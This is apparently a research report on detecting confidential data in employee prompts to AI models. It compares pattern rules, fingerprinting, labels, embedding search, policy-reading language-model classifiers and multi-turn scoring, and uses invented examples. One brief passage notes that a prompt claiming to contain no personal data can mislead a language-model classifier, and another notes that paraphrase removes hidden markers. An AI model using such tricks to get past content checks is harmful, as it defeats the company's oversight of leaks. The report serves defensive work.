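These figures contain little information about pay or takeover plans. Harmonic would probably count the Dana prompt as employee data, LayerX as financial data and Cyberhaven as HR data, and all three firms combine pay with other material.

Campus Technology's *Study* (2025) breaks down the 8.5% of prompts that Harmonic found to contain sensitive data. Employee data, including payroll, personal identifiers and performance reviews, made up 26.8% of the sensitive prompts, or about 2.3% of all prompts. Legal and financial data made up 14.9%, or 1.3% of all prompts. That category includes sales pipelines and investment portfolios as well as mergers and acquisitions, so prompts like the Larkspur one must make up less than 1.3% of all prompts. Harmonic's full report divides the category into six parts, but the widely quoted figures give only the total.

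In its 2026 report, LayerX found sensitive data of some kind in 6.48% of conversations. Personal data, which includes names and email addresses, appeared in 5.81%, and financial data, such as payroll, credit card numbers and forecasts, appeared in 0.96%. Only 0.67% of conversations therefore contained financial or technical secrets without personal data. A pasted email with an ordinary signature could count towards the 6.48%, but LayerX's published examples of sensitive data don't include deal terms.

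Source code is the best documented of the four. Coles reports that it makes up 18.7% of the sensitive data going into AI tools, compared with 4.8% for HR and employee records. The 2026 Cyberhaven report puts code at 8.3%, but that is a share of all data put into AI tools, sensitive or not, so the two figures don't show that code's share fell.

There is no separate figure for credentials. Harmonic groups access keys with proprietary source code, which together make up 5.6% of sensitive prompts, and counts some authentication information as customer data. LayerX's technical category, at 0.94% of conversations, combines keys and tokens with IP addresses, which don't grant access by themselves. A separate count would be useful, because credentials are the easiest of these secrets to define and the count would be easier to compare between firms than the other figures.

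### What sellers' figures can support

The firms have a commercial interest in reporting large numbers. Coles is Cyberhaven's vice-president of marketing, and The Hacker News (2026) published LayerX's 2026 findings as a contribution from a commercial partner. Their recommendations also tend to match what they sell. LayerX sells a browser extension, and its October report concludes that "only browser-level enforcement can deliver the visibility and control required" to contain transfers of sensitive files.

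The figures could still be accurate, and logs of real use have an advantage over surveys, since people forget what they pasted or prefer not to admit it. But outsiders can't inspect the logs, and the percentages measure what a detector flagged, which may differ a good deal from what was confidential. The customers are also not a random sample of companies. They may have more secrets than most, which would raise the rate, or their staff may be more careful because they know software is checking them.

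The logs also miss some of the ways data reaches assistants. Harmonic Security's *GenAI Data Exposure* describes a sample of web-based tools recorded through a browser extension, which leaves out much of what happens in desktop programs. *Beyond Shadow AI* (2026), from Netskope, another security vendor, argues that the main risk has moved from pasted prompts to connectors, which let an assistant fetch company data itself. Netskope saw traffic through one common type of connector quadruple in ten weeks. LayerX found that only 0.16% of users had any connector, so that growth may have started from a very small base.

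Surveys give much higher numbers because they count people rather than prompts. In one survey reported by ASIS International, 43% said they share sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. People Matters reports that 57% of employees at large American companies admitted entering confidential company data, in a January 2025 survey for TELUS Digital. These results can be consistent with low rates per prompt. The median user in LayerX's 2026 data had 12 conversations. If 6.48% of conversations contain sensitive data and those conversations are spread randomly across users, someone with 12 conversations has a 55% chance of at least one containing sensitive data.

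Independent measurements are harder to find because academics rarely have access to company traffic. The study of shared conversations by Mollaeefar and colleagues is independent, but it does not measure how often company secrets leak. Other academic work uses the vendors' numbers. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) cites Cyberhaven's 34.8% figure as evidence of leakage but does not test it.

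According to the vendors' data, detectors at companies that pay for monitoring flag something in roughly one prompt in 40 to one in 12, and in a much larger share of uploaded files. Much of what they flag is personal data. A substantial but probably shrinking part of AI use goes through accounts the employer doesn't control. The data are not enough to estimate how many pay decisions or deal terms leave a typical company, and they don't show whether anyone who received the material used it.

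## How does traditional data loss prevention recognise confidential content, and what does it miss in a chat?

Established DLP methods still work best on email attachments and file transfers. *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat*, by Davis (2026), argues that commercial products now include machine learning but that "most detection relies on regular expressions or keywords". Older open-source tools used regular expressions alone, according to *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026).

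The traditional methods are pattern rules, exact matching, fingerprinting and sensitivity labels. All of them depend on someone having described, stored or tagged the content beforehand. That works well for a customer database, but the Dana prompt contains a decision that may not be written down anywhere else yet.

### Pattern rules and keyword lists

A pattern rule is a fixed test for text of a known form. Many use a regular expression, which is a compact description of a string of characters, such as "sixteen digits, with or without spaces". Plenty of harmless numbers also have sixteen digits, so a rule for payment cards adds a checksum. Card issuers choose the last digit of each number so that the whole number passes the Luhn test. On the dummy number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the test works like this:

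1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. The 4 becomes 8 and seven of the 1s become 2s. (If doubling gives more than 9, subtract 9, but that doesn't happen here.)
2. Add up all the digits: 8 + (7 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30.
3. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10, so this one passes.

If someone mistypes the last digit as 2, the total is 31 and the number fails. For any first fifteen digits, exactly one final digit passes, so the test rejects nine in ten random sixteen-digit numbers. A company that handles millions of order numbers will still get many false alarms.

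Rules therefore check for supporting evidence nearby. Microsoft's *Credit card number* rule matches 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn test, but with high confidence only if an expiry date or a listed word, such as "cardholder" or "Visa", appears within 300 characters. The list includes "transaction" and "reference number", so an order number in the format of a card number could trigger a high-confidence match if it passes the Luhn test. The rule also ignores numbers that banks reserve for testing, so an administrator who types 4111 1111 1111 1111 to test the software will probably see no warning.

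Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* recommends that high-confidence rules act on about five to ten matches and low-confidence rules on 20 or more. Those thresholds make sense for a spreadsheet of customers but work badly in a chat, where a prompt may contain only one secret.

Keyword lists are simpler still. Orion Security, which sells a newer kind of DLP, traces the field back to "dirty word lists" of sensitive terms. These lists still work when the words are unusual. A bank that gives each deal an invented code name can list the names and expect few false alarms, but the list itself then needs protection because it contains the code name of every secret deal. The target's real name is a much less useful keyword, since "Larkspur" also appears in every news story about the company.

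Pattern rules still work best on credentials, because many cloud services issue keys with a fixed prefix and length. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Test a File Against DLP Sensitive Information Types* reports that Microsoft added 42 patterns for credentials used with Azure, GitHub, Amazon, Google and others. A password someone made up has no fixed format, so a rule has to rely on nearby text such as "password=".

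### Exact matching against company records

Exact matching looks for the company's own data instead of a general pattern. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes a version in which an administrator supplies a table of up to 100 million rows, which the company can refresh daily. The software turns each value into a hash, a code that is hard to turn back into the original, and uploads only the hashes. It mixes an extra value, called a salt, into the calculation so that a thief can't look the hashes up in a ready-made list. To check a message, it hashes the relevant text the same way and looks for identical hashes.

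The software first searches for a primary element, such as an employee number, which must follow a recognisable pattern. If it finds one, it looks nearby for supporting elements from the table, such as that employee's name and salary.

If a payroll clerk copies 50 rows of the salary table into an assistant, the software finds 50 matches with almost no risk of a false alarm, because each row has an employee number with the correct name and salary. A detector that understood the text would probably add little here.

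### Fingerprinting, and why paraphrase defeats it

Fingerprinting looks for text copied from a particular document. In one common approach, the software splits the document into overlapping sequences of words and stores a hash of each sequence. It then splits and hashes new text in the same way and counts the matches.

Take a sentence from a board memo: "We would go to $41 a share for Larkspur but no higher." It has twelve words and therefore ten three-word sequences:

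- we would go
- would go to
- go to $41
- to $41 a
- $41 a share
- a share for
- share for Larkspur
- for Larkspur but
- Larkspur but no
- but no higher

The score is the number of these sequences that appear in the new text, divided by ten.

| New text | Shared sequences | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The Larkspur prompt, which copies the sentence | 10 | 100% |
| The same prompt with $41 changed to $42 | 7 | 70% |
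| Public news: "The company has bid $41 a share for Larkspur" | 3 | 30% |
| Paraphrase: "Our ceiling for Larkspur is $41 a share" | 1 | 10% |

Changing one word in the middle removes the three sequences that contained it. The paraphrase reveals the whole secret but has only "$41 a share" in common with the original. A threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase would also flag the harmless news item, which scores three times as high.

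The result also depends on what the tool divides by. If the memo has 3,000 words, it has 2,998 sequences, and the copied sentence accounts for only 0.3% of them. Dividing by the prompt's own twelve sequences would give 83%. A tool that measures how much of the memo appears in the prompt can therefore miss a short extract that would be caught by a tool that measures how much of the prompt comes from the memo.

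Commercial versions differ. Kaspersky's *Document templates* describes comparing fragments of a file with stored fragments and flagging the file when the match reaches a chosen level. Microsoft designs its fingerprints mainly for standard forms. For example, a company uploads a blank patent form, and the software recognises completed ones. The template needs at least 256 characters, and each customer can store only about 100 fingerprints, which is too few to cover every board memo. Administrators can set the required match anywhere from 30% to 90%, or require identical text, in which case even a small change prevents a match. Microsoft gives 50%, 70% and 90% as example settings for low, medium and high confidence.

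The survey *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments* (Gupta and Singh, 2022) rates this kind of matching as very strong on unmodified data, with very few false positives but no ability to interpret meaning. Assistants make that weakness more important because they reduce the effort of rewriting confidential text. An employee can now paraphrase a memo without meaning to evade a check, by asking an approved assistant to shorten it and pasting the result into an unapproved assistant.

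### Labels and the clipboard

A rule based on sensitivity labels doesn't have to examine a file's wording. If an employee tries to upload a file labelled "Highly Confidential" to ChatGPT, the software reads the label and blocks the upload. This can protect the Larkspur memo even if no keyword or fingerprint matches it, provided somebody labelled it correctly.

But the label belongs to the file. Gupta and Singh point out that tagging in general preserves the identity of the file but not of the confidential data inside it. When an employee copies a paragraph from the memo and pastes it into a browser, Microsoft evaluates the pasted text independently of how the company classified the source. The paragraph goes through unless it matches some other rule.

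Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* describes a setting that intervenes one step earlier by stopping people from copying text out of a protected file. This preserves some of the label's value, but it also hinders people who need to quote the file for legitimate work, and it doesn't stop an employee from typing a prompt from memory.

### The three prompts and their twins

The table assumes that employees type or paste short text, that the company has sensible rules and that the software can inspect the prompt.

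| Text | Pattern or keyword | Exact match | Fingerprint | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's new salary | Missed, unless a rule covers "band 7" | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Question about typical salaries | Flagged if "salary" is a keyword | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Larkspur price limit | Flagged if "Larkspur" is a keyword | Missed | Flagged only if copied from a stored memo | Missed |
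| News of the Larkspur bid | Flagged by the same keyword | Allowed | Allowed, unless the threshold is very low | Allowed |
| Log with a live password | Flagged if the format or nearby text is familiar | Flagged only if the company stored its passwords as hashes | Missed | Missed |
| Tutorial with a placeholder | Often flagged by the same rule | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Exact matching fails on the Dana prompt for three reasons. The prompt has no employee number for the search to start from. It has "182k" where the payroll table would have 182,000. The raise hasn't happened yet, so even a table refreshed that morning would contain Dana's old salary.

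Keywords do worst on the hard negatives. A company could add "band 7" to its list, but the filter would then flag a colleague who asks what the bands mean. Microsoft's *Sensitive information type REGEX validators and additional check* describes a setting that ignores specified values, so an administrator can reduce false alarms on the tutorial by excluding common placeholders. No list of keywords or excluded values can separate the Larkspur prompt from the news item, because "but no higher" is an ordinary phrase. For a similar reason, a payments company adds a trained model to the pattern rules in its gateway, a server that routes its requests to AI models (*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, 2026).

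### Can these tools see a prompt at all?

Critics of traditional DLP often make the stronger claim that it can't see what employees send to assistants. ITWeb Brainstorm gives the example of someone who pastes a quarterly forecast into a free AI account. It reports that none of the company's existing controls apply and that the transfer "disappears into encrypted web traffic". Orion Security similarly warns that companies lose sight of data when it enters AI systems they don't control.

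Data loss prevention software can miss confidential text in a chat because it never receives the text, or because it has no rule that recognises the text as confidential. Current products can inspect prompts on the employee's device, in the browser and on the network.

Microsoft's endpoint software runs on the user's device and checks text when someone pastes it into Edge, Chrome, Firefox or Safari. Depending on the company's settings, it records the paste, blocks it but lets the user override the block, or blocks it outright. It can read the text because the browser doesn't encrypt it until sending it. The software needs a list of websites to watch, and the Windows versions of Chrome and Firefox need an extension.

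Checking only pasted text misses typed prompts. Microsoft's Edge for Business browser can inspect typed text too. In a Microsoft demonstration, the presenter types sensitive content into DeepSeek, and the browser blocks it when the presenter presses submit.

On the network, a company's own server can decrypt web traffic from the laptops the company manages, inspect it and encrypt it again before sending it on. Cloudflare sells a service that categorises prompts by what they contain and what they ask for. One of its example prompts contains the user's home address, and another asks for Jane Doe's address and date of birth.

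The general claim is false, then, but there are gaps. For consumer AI services, Edge's protection works only on Windows 10 and 11 devices that the employer manages, and the employee must be signed in to a work or school account. Microsoft charges extra for the feature on a pay-as-you-go basis. Its list of 21 supported services includes ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, but not Claude. An employer could still monitor pastes into Claude by adding Claude's address to the endpoint software's list, but that wouldn't cover typed text.

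Microsoft warns that Meta AI and Runway sometimes send encoded content to changing addresses, which can interfere with the policy. If a company blocks unsafe use of a listed service, managed laptops can open that service only in Edge, so employees can't avoid the check by switching browsers. On an unmanaged laptop, the policies cover only the employee's work profile and apps that the company manages, so they miss an employee who opens a personal browser profile or uses a phone at home.

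Many failures are probably just mistakes in the settings. In *DLP Policy*, a discussion on Microsoft's user forum, an administrator could block file uploads to AI sites but not pastes. Another user suggested that they had probably listed the sites in the general settings, while the paste check uses only a list attached to the rule itself. If so, the software could have inspected those pastes, but the company hadn't added the sites to the rule.

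An administrator can find out which failure a company has by adding a nonsense word to the keyword list and typing it into an assistant. If nothing happens, the software isn't receiving the prompt or has the wrong settings. If the software blocks the nonsense word but allows the Larkspur price limit, the problem is recognition. Monitoring more devices won't fix a recognition problem, which calls for a better classifier. That classifier still won't catch prompts typed on an employee's unmonitored phone. In ITWeb's example, a well-configured paste check would have scanned the quarterly forecast but might still have allowed it, because a forecast has no fixed form.

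### Survey and test results

The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. Among respondents whose organisation had lost data, only 16% said that DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. Only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data that staff had sent to generative AI tools.

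The second figure suggests that many companies have poor visibility even though products exist to improve it. The first is harder to interpret, because respondents may not count a blocked leak as a significant incident, or as data loss at all. The survey's sponsor, Jazz, sells a replacement for rule-based DLP.

Two papers from the SANS Technology Institute, a cybersecurity college, address the question more directly. In one, *Can Your Security Stack Handle AI?*, Roth (2025) tested DLP, access controls, logging and monitoring against five categories of threat on several AI platforms. The abstract in the institute's *Research Review Journal* (2026) reports "strong protection for privacy and data leakage" but serious weaknesses against social engineering, meaning attempts to manipulate people or, here, the AI. This is evidence that older controls have some use with assistants. But the abstract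 gives no detection rates and doesn't describe the test data, so it's unclear whether the controls caught material such as deal terms or only card numbers, which would be much less informative.

The other paper, Gullickson's *When DLP Falls Short* (2026), examines a backup for DLP called microsegmentation, which divides a network into small zones and restricts traffic between them. In the summary, which gives no measurements, Gullickson concludes that effective protection needs both content-aware defences and network controls that work regardless of the application. A network rule wouldn't need to recognise salaries to stop a payroll server from contacting any AI service, but it couldn't stop a manager with permission to use ChatGPT from typing the Dana prompt.

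### Hidden markers

A company can also mark a document so that software recognises it without judging its meaning. Raz and colleagues hide an identifier in the text and call a document that carries one a canary. They replace ordinary spaces with similar-looking ones, insert invisible characters or swap Latin letters for lookalike Cyrillic ones. A filter checks for the identifier before the assistant processes the text. Unlike a sensitivity label, the identifier can survive a paste because it is part of the copied text.

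In tests on 100 Wikipedia articles, a combination of the three techniques survived copying, pasting and ordinary text clean-up every time. The filter produced no false alarms in 800 checks for a valid identifier in unmarked articles. Checking for markers took less than a millisecond, and the software could mark 500 files in under half a second.

The markers survive only when the employee copies enough of the document. The identifier takes up 18 bytes, and the version that replaces spaces needs four spaces for each byte, or 72. The Larkspur sentence has only 11. That version also fills spaces from the beginning of the document, so a paragraph copied from page three of a long memo would contain no marker.

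Raz and colleagues also had a language model generate decoy documents whose word choices encode the identifier. Adding invisible characters and lookalike letters to these decoys gave 97% recovery even after a clean-up that removed every unusual character. A decoy can only reveal that someone has taken the decoy itself, so it would not detect an employee pasting the real Larkspur memo.

None of the markers survived when a language model paraphrased the text, so they share fingerprinting's main weakness. Unlike the company's own software, a filter run by an AI provider could recognise a marked memo that an employee pasted into a chat on a home laptop. That would require the provider's cooperation, and Raz and colleagues tested the idea with a filter in front of their own model. The marker also stays in place when the information stops being secret, so a marked memo about closing the Leeds office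 would still set off the filter after the firm had announced the closure.

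## How do newer detectors judge meaning?

Newer detectors use machine-learning models and can sometimes recognise a secret that an employee has reworded, which fingerprinting cannot do. They fall into four main families, and many products combine them. The table shows what each family might return for the Larkspur prompt, with invented scores.

| Family | What the company supplies | Possible output |
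|---|---|---|
| Tagger | A choice of categories, plus examples if it wants new ones | "Larkspur" is a company; "$41 a share" is a price |
| Classifier | A ready-made category, a description or labelled examples | Mergers and acquisitions: 0.88 |
| Similarity search | Its confidential documents | 0.84 similar to the third paragraph of the board memo |
| Language model with a policy | Written rules | Violation: reveals a price limit in an unannounced deal |

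### Taggers

A tagger splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and labels each one. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI (2026) released for anyone to download, uses 33 labels. One is for ordinary text, and the other 32 cover eight categories of sensitive text. Each category has four labels, which mark the beginning, middle or end of a sensitive passage, or a passage of a single token. The software then picks the most plausible sequence of labels, so it won't mark the middle of a phone number without its beginning. Users can adjust this step to favour recall or precision.

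The model labels every token in one pass, which makes it fast. An example in OpenAI's documentation took 65 milliseconds, and the model can run on a laptop.

Its eight categories include names, account numbers and secrets such as passwords, but not pay or deal terms. In the Dana prompt it might mark "Dana", but it has no salary label for "182k". To add one, a company has to train the model further on examples rather than write an instruction.

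Taggers also depend heavily on nearby clues. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic text, Privacy Filter found 71% of secrets when a phrase just before the secret identified it, 42% when the phrase came afterwards, and 36% when there was no such phrase.

### Classifiers

A classifier reads a whole document or prompt and returns a score for each category. The company sets a threshold and flags anything that scores above it. Microsoft supplies ready-made categories, including "Merger and acquisition files", which covers letters of intent and term sheets, and "Paystub", which covers salary statements.

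These categories describe types of document, so a term sheet's score would probably not change after the deal becomes public. A short prompt may also look nothing like the documents a classifier recognises. Microsoft warns that its source-code classifier works only when most of the text is code, so it could miss a few lines of secret code in a question.

Some vendors let customers define their own categories. Help Net Security's *Nightfall’s AI File Classifier Detectors bring LLM intelligence to unstructured IP protection* describes a product that builds a category from a plain-language description or sample files. The announcement gives no measured results.

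Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025) describes a classifier built for prompts. The classifier runs several models in parallel, and Cloudflare expects each model to take less than a second on a typical request. One of the classifier's topics covers "financial numbers or confidential business data", which is broad enough to include both the Larkspur prompt and a question about the published bid.

### Similarity search

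Similarity search relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent a text. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The company embeds passages from its confidential documents and stores the results. When a prompt arrives, the software embeds it and looks for the closest stored passage.

Detectors usually compare the two lists by cosine similarity. They multiply the matching numbers, add the products, and divide the total by the lengths of both lists, treating each list as a geometric arrow. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same with two. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Identical lists score 1. Cloudflare, which uses a similar search to find past prompts, reports a typical time of about half a second.

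The company still has to choose a similarity threshold. *CopyShield* (2026), a benchmark for copyright protection, sets its threshold by measuring how similar unrelated passages are. Their similarity scores averaged about 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.095. Adding 3.09 standard deviations to that average gives a threshold of about 0.625. If the scores follow a bell curve, only one unrelated pair in a thousand should exceed it.

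Unrelated passages are easy to rule out, but a news story about the Larkspur bid shares its subject with the board memo and could easily score above 0.625. *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (2013) suggests partly fixing this problem in the older fingerprinting method by comparing new text with harmless documents as well as confidential ones. A company using embeddings could do the same by also storing embeddings of its press releases.

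Small changes in wording can also reverse a sentence's meaning while barely affecting its similarity score. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safeguard that used cosine similarity to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same thing. The safeguard caught none of 56 harmful changes. One change turned an instruction to withhold a drug into an instruction to administer it, and the two versions scored 0.96. Changed quantities were among the worst cases.

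Frias's test sets were small and did not involve leak detection. In leak detection, this insensitivity sometimes helps. For example, changing $41 to $42 in the board sentence lowers its fingerprint score but probably wouldn't hide it from a similarity search. But the search may also be poor at distinguishing "we would go to $41 but no higher" from "the company has bid $41". The choice of embedding model matters, because some that Frias tested distinguished reversals from paraphrases much better than others.

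### Language models with a written policy

Detectors in the fourth family take a text and a written policy and return a verdict, often with reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts these detectors with an ordinary classifier, which learns from labelled examples and never receives the policy behind the labels. With a policy-reading model, a company can start protecting price limits by adding a sentence to its rules. This approach suits companies with few labelled examples, though OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate.

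Reasoning makes detectors slower. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) timed several models that check text for harmful content. Three with fixed categories took between 0.8 and 1.4 seconds per example. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model took 8 seconds at its lowest reasoning setting and 63 at its highest, and the highest setting was also the least accurate. Employees are unlikely to tolerate a minute's delay when they send a prompt.

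Models that apply written policies can be much faster. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a model that selects the relevant policy from a tree and then classifies the text, taking 240 milliseconds on average. In some areas, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers and sends only the relevant content to its reasoning model.

These models can be too cautious. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) gave models 514 texts, two-thirds of them corporate emails, and asked them to remove whatever a written policy made confidential. The run that removed the largest share of sensitive facts (80.9%) kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones. Rewriting an email is harder than flagging it, and newer models may do better. But some of the policies were very broad, and one covered all strategic, financial, operational and legal information. A company with a policy that broad should expect many false alarms.

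The text being inspected can also mislead the model. Cloudflare warns that a general language model may misclassify personal data if the prompt includes a statement that it contains none.

### SafeGPT, a pipeline in three stages

*SafeGPT* combines several of these methods in its input-side check:

1. Pattern rules look for keys, tokens, card numbers and social security numbers, which takes less than a millisecond.
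2. A tagger trained on company data marks entities such as customers and internal projects.
3. A similarity check compares the prompt with a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them, which comes from the company's own documents.

The software combines the results into a risk level, then blocks the prompt, warns the user or replaces the sensitive words. In one example, the first stage detects a live key in an engineer's error log. In another, the third stage identifies "Project OrionX", mentioned in a request for strategic advice, as an unreleased project.

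The paper's introduction reports 92% precision, 87% recall and a false-positive rate below 12%, but its results tables don't support those figures. The most relevant test uses invented prompts from healthcare, finance and other businesses. Its percentages imply just 22 unsafe prompts and 28 safe ones, with these results:

| Detector | Unsafe prompts flagged (of 22) | Safe prompts flagged (of 28) | Precision |
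|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGPT | 15 | 22 | 40.5% |
| Pattern rules alone | 15 | 14 | 51.7% |
| Entity recognition alone | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Keyword list | 22 | 14 | 61.1% |

SafeGPT flagged 78.6% of the safe prompts but only 68.2% of the unsafe ones. Flagging all 50 prompts would have given better precision (44%) and perfect recall. The paper attributes the false alarms to the knowledge graph, which matched proprietary terms in harmless contexts, and to a deliberate preference for over-blocking. That preference is harder to justify because SafeGPT caught no more unsafe prompts than pattern rules alone.

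On a second set, which contained personal data, SafeGPT's recall was 70%, compared with 66.7% for pattern rules, and neither raised a false alarm. Removing the pattern rules from SafeGPT cut its recall to 15%, but removing the tagger or the knowledge graph changed nothing. A third set tested for policy violations in the assistant's answers, and SafeGPT detected them perfectly. Across all three sets combined, its precision was still only about 82% and its recall about 80%.

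All the prompts were synthetic, and the paper has no separate results for pay or deal terms. It also didn't test speed at scale or deliberate evasion. It used so few business prompts that another set might rank the detectors differently. *SafeGPT* shows clearly how to arrange such a pipeline, but gives no good evidence that the later stages help detect business secrets.

### Credentials: format, randomness and whether the key works

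Detectors often look for credentials by format and randomness. Shannon entropy is a common measure of randomness, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the string. A string of seventeen x's has an entropy of 0 bits per character, and a string of seventeen different characters has 4.1.

The measure can't reliably separate a real password from a placeholder. The placeholder "your-api-key-here" scores 3.3, while "Summer2026!", which is probably someone's password, scores 3.1. Sample keys can be as random as real ones, and OpenAI lists them among the harmless strings that Privacy Filter may flag.

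Software can check whether some credentials work. GitHub's *About evaluating alerts* describes asking the service that issued a key whether it is still active. GitHub can't check every type of credential, so the result may be "unknown". No outside service could confirm that the database password in the log prompt is real, so a detector has to rely on context, such as whether the surrounding text is a tutorial or a real error log. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes using this kind of context to reduce false alarms.

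### Pay: a person, a figure and a status

A detector looking for salaries has to link a figure to a person. Marking "Dana" and "182k" separately is not enough, because both also appear in "Dana's van has done 182k miles". A language model should easily link a name to a figure within one sentence, but this is harder when the two are far apart. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on texts that introduced a code word for an account number and gave the number much later, and found that recall fell as the distance between them grew.

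The detector also has to account for whether the figure has been disclosed. The team hasn't heard about Dana's raise, while a listed company may publish its chief executive's pay in its annual report. The detector needs information about the sender too. Cloudflare's example policy lets HR staff ask an assistant for personal data but blocks the same request from engineers.

### Deal terms: what the company has announced

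Text about deal terms often doesn't show whether they are still confidential. "We are bidding $41 a share for Larkspur" has the same words the day before the announcement and the day after. Even a better language model can't tell from the sentence alone whether the bid is public, so it needs a current record of what the company has announced. Searching the web for news of the bid instead is risky, because the search could reveal the plan.

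Suppose a pipeline like SafeGPT's checks the Larkspur prompt before the announcement. The pattern rules find nothing. The tagger finds a company and a share price, which earns 0.6 out of 1. The third stage looks for the most similar fact that the knowledge graph marks as unannounced, and finds the price limit, with a similarity of 0.9. *SafeGPT* doesn't give a formula for combining scores, so suppose the company uses this one:

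risk = 0.4 × entity score + 0.6 × graph score

The result is 0.24 + 0.54 = 0.78, and the company flags anything that scores 0.7 or more. The table compares this prompt with two other sentences, before and after the announcement. All the scores are invented.

| Text | Day before | Announcement day, one status for the whole deal | Announcement day, a status for each fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We are bidding $41 a share for Larkspur" | 0.78, flagged | 0.24, allowed | 0.66, allowed |
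| The Larkspur prompt | 0.78, flagged | 0.24, wrongly allowed | 0.78, flagged |
| "Forty-one is as far as we go on this one" | 0.50, wrongly allowed | 0.08, wrongly allowed | 0.50, wrongly allowed |

The announcement makes the bid public, but the limit stays secret, because Larkspur's shareholders could still hold out for more. If the graph has one status for the whole deal, changing it to "announced" also removes protection from the limit, so the graph needs a separate status for the target, the price and the limit. Somebody has to keep each one current. If an update is a day late, the press office will get warnings about details that its press release has already made public.

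Even with perfect records, no threshold classifies all three texts correctly on announcement day. The public sentence scores 0.66 because it resembles the secret limit. The last sentence reveals that limit to anyone who knows the subject, but it names no company and scores only 0.50. Any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag the public sentence.

A threshold may also stop working when the prompts change. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) describes a personal-data detector whose thresholds were set using chatbot conversations, and warns that other kinds of text may need different thresholds. A bank that sets its threshold using engineers' prompts should test it again before applying it to the deal team's prompts.

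### Secrets spread over several prompts

An employee can reveal the Larkspur limit without typing it. Suppose they ask for Larkspur's latest share price, which is $31.50, and then for the price with a 30% premium, which is $40.95. Finally, they ask for a polite way to tell a seller that this is their last offer. A check on each message alone would probably allow all three, but together they reveal the target and the most the buyer will pay.

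*CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) proposes keeping a running score of the personal data in a conversation. Each type of data has a weight, such as 0.6 for a name or salary and 0.5 for a location. The score rises faster than the sum of the weights, because each type reveals more when combined with others. With Panjwani's settings, the score is the sum of the weights multiplied by 1 + 0.3 × (number of types − 1).

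Suppose a manager mentions Dana, then the Leeds office, then 182k, in separate messages:

| After the message about | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |
| Leeds | (0.6 + 0.5) × 1.3 | 1.43 |
| 182k | (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.6) × 1.6 | 2.72 |

The weights alone add up to 1.7, but the score passes Panjwani's main threshold of 2.0 at the third message. The software then replaces the real details throughout the conversation with false ones before sending it to the model.

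Panjwani tested this on four synthetic conversations and reports that no real personal data reached the model. A filter that checked each message separately let through three to six types of it. The claim of zero exposure is hard to reconcile with the method, which sends messages unchanged until the score reaches the threshold. In the example above, the provider would already have received "Dana" and "Leeds". The system also counts only data that its tagger recognises, and it has no category for deal terms, so it would miss the three Larkspur questions.

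Studies of AI agents differ on when leaks occur. *Loose Lips* (2026) found that six-turn dialogues leaked up to three times as much distinct information as a typical first turn. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found that about 60% of first-time disclosures through agents' behaviour came between the first and third steps, and another 22% between the tenth and twentieth. Neither result transfers directly to employees typing prompts, but both suggest that a company should check conversations throughout.

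A language model could look for the Larkspur limit by rereading the whole conversation after each message. For 20 messages, that means reading 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 messages instead of 20, which adds cost and delay. Cloudflare attaches an identifier to each conversation in its logs so that investigators can reconstruct it, but only after the prompts have been sent. Checking the full conversation would still miss the limit if a banker asked about the premium in one assistant and a lawyer drafted the final offer in another.

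## How can a classifier be trained when real examples are few and secret?

A company may hold only a dozen merger memos, and its lawyers may not let the people who build a classifier read them. No public collection closely resembles these memos. Harmless text is plentiful but varied, from lunch orders to supply contracts, and the classifier must not flag any of it. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise* (2026) notes that developers usually make synthetic data by training a generator to imitate real records, which a duty of confidentiality can forbid.

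### Secret papers, public papers and everything else

The natural first approach, training a classifier to tell a company's secret documents from its public ones, goes wrong on text that belongs to neither group. *Text Classification for Data Loss Prevention* (Hart, Manadhata and Johnson, 2011) gives an early and clear account of why. Park had described earlier work on the problem at IBM in *A Text Mining Approach to Confidential Document Detection for Data Loss Prevention* (2010).

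The classifier learns which words are more common in the secret documents than in the public ones. Suppose a firm's secret documents discuss prices and lenders, while its public documents describe products. If an employee asks a question about a mortgage that also mentions prices and lenders, the classifier flags it because none of the harmless examples it was trained on used those words.

Hart and colleagues called their remedy "supplement and adjust". They supplemented the harmless examples with many documents unrelated to the company, such as Wikipedia articles, so that the classifier would learn that "lender" often appears in harmless text. But harmless examples then far outnumbered secret ones, so a classifier could make few training errors by labeling almost everything harmless. They therefore also adjusted the decision threshold to flag more documents, and used a second classifier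 to remove false alarms.

They tested this on real leaks that WikiLeaks and other archives had published, including papers from the military contractor DynCorp, the Mormon church and the Transcendental Meditation movement. They also used Enron emails that a US regulator had made public. In every test, the classifier missed fewer than 3% of the secret documents, and fewer than 1% of its warnings were false.

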